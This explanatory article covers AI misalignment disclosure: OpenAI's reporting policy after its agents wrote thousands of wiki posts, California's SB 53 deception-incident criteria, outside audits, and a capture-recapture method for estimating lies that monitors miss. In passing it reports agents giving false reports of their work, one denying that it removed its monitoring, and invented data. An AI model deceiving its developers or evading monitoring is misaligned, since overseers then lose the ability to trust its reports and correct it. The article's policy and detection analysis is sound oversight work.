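OpenAI adopted its disclosure policy after outsiders exposed an incident that it hadn't made public. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had written on a little-used German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could find the posts because they were on a public website, but they could not have found a false report that an agent gave to an OpenAI employee.

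Under the new policy, any employee can flag a suspected case, and those who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, can take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay publication of the details. In ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the policy a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary".

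A disclosure policy makes it harder for a company to hide what it finds, but it also makes findings more damaging to the company, so by itself it can give the company another reason not to search. Kaplow and Shavell's theory of self-reporting suggests a partial solution, which is to treat companies that report their own incidents more leniently than those whose incidents someone else discovers. This only works if outsiders have a real chance of discovering incidents that companies don't report.

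Outside auditors can provide that chance if they have enough access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out their own investigation of the alignment problems behind the July incident. But an audit of this kind begins only after someone has noticed an incident. To find incidents that went unnoticed, auditors would need to examine ordinary sessions that had set off no alarm, and to choose those sessions themselves.

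### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, makes some reporting compulsory. It applies to companies that develop the most computationally intensive models, and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One of the four kinds of incident concerns deception, and it has to meet three conditions:

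- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The coding agent's false report about the login page meets only the second condition. The agent that denied removing its monitoring comes closer to qualifying, but its developer would probably have to report the episode only if it also showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Invented earnings data wouldn't qualify either. OpenAI's voluntary policy therefore covers many kinds of dishonesty that the law doesn't.

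SB 53 gives large developers some responsibility for looking for safety incidents. They must publish a framework that explains how they identify critical safety incidents and how they manage the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report serious dangers. But it doesn't require an outside audit, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the July breach. The reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so companies don't have to report incidents they never discover.

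### Lies that nobody records

OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged every interaction that staff had independently reported. But staff can report only what they notice, and misconduct that is obvious to them is probably also easy for a monitor to recognise. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor missed in real use.

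Comparing two detection methods can sometimes provide an estimate of how many lies go undetected. Suppose the monitors find 100 lies and a second method finds 50, including 25 that the monitors also found. The monitors caught half of the lies that the second method found. If the two methods are independent, the monitors probably caught about half of all the lies, so there are around 200 in total. Together the methods found 125, so about 75 remain undetected.

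OpenAI has a reasoning model that could serve as the second method. It reads conversations for signs that the user was poorly served, including subtle signs that users don't know they are giving. These signs are a different kind of evidence from a model's activations or reasoning, so they may reveal lies that the monitors miss. For example, a developer who finds the login page broken will come back and complain. But the estimate counts only lies that at least one of the methods has some chance of catching. A lie that is convincing enough to satisfy the user and leaves no trace that a monitor recognises won't appear on either list or in the estimated total.
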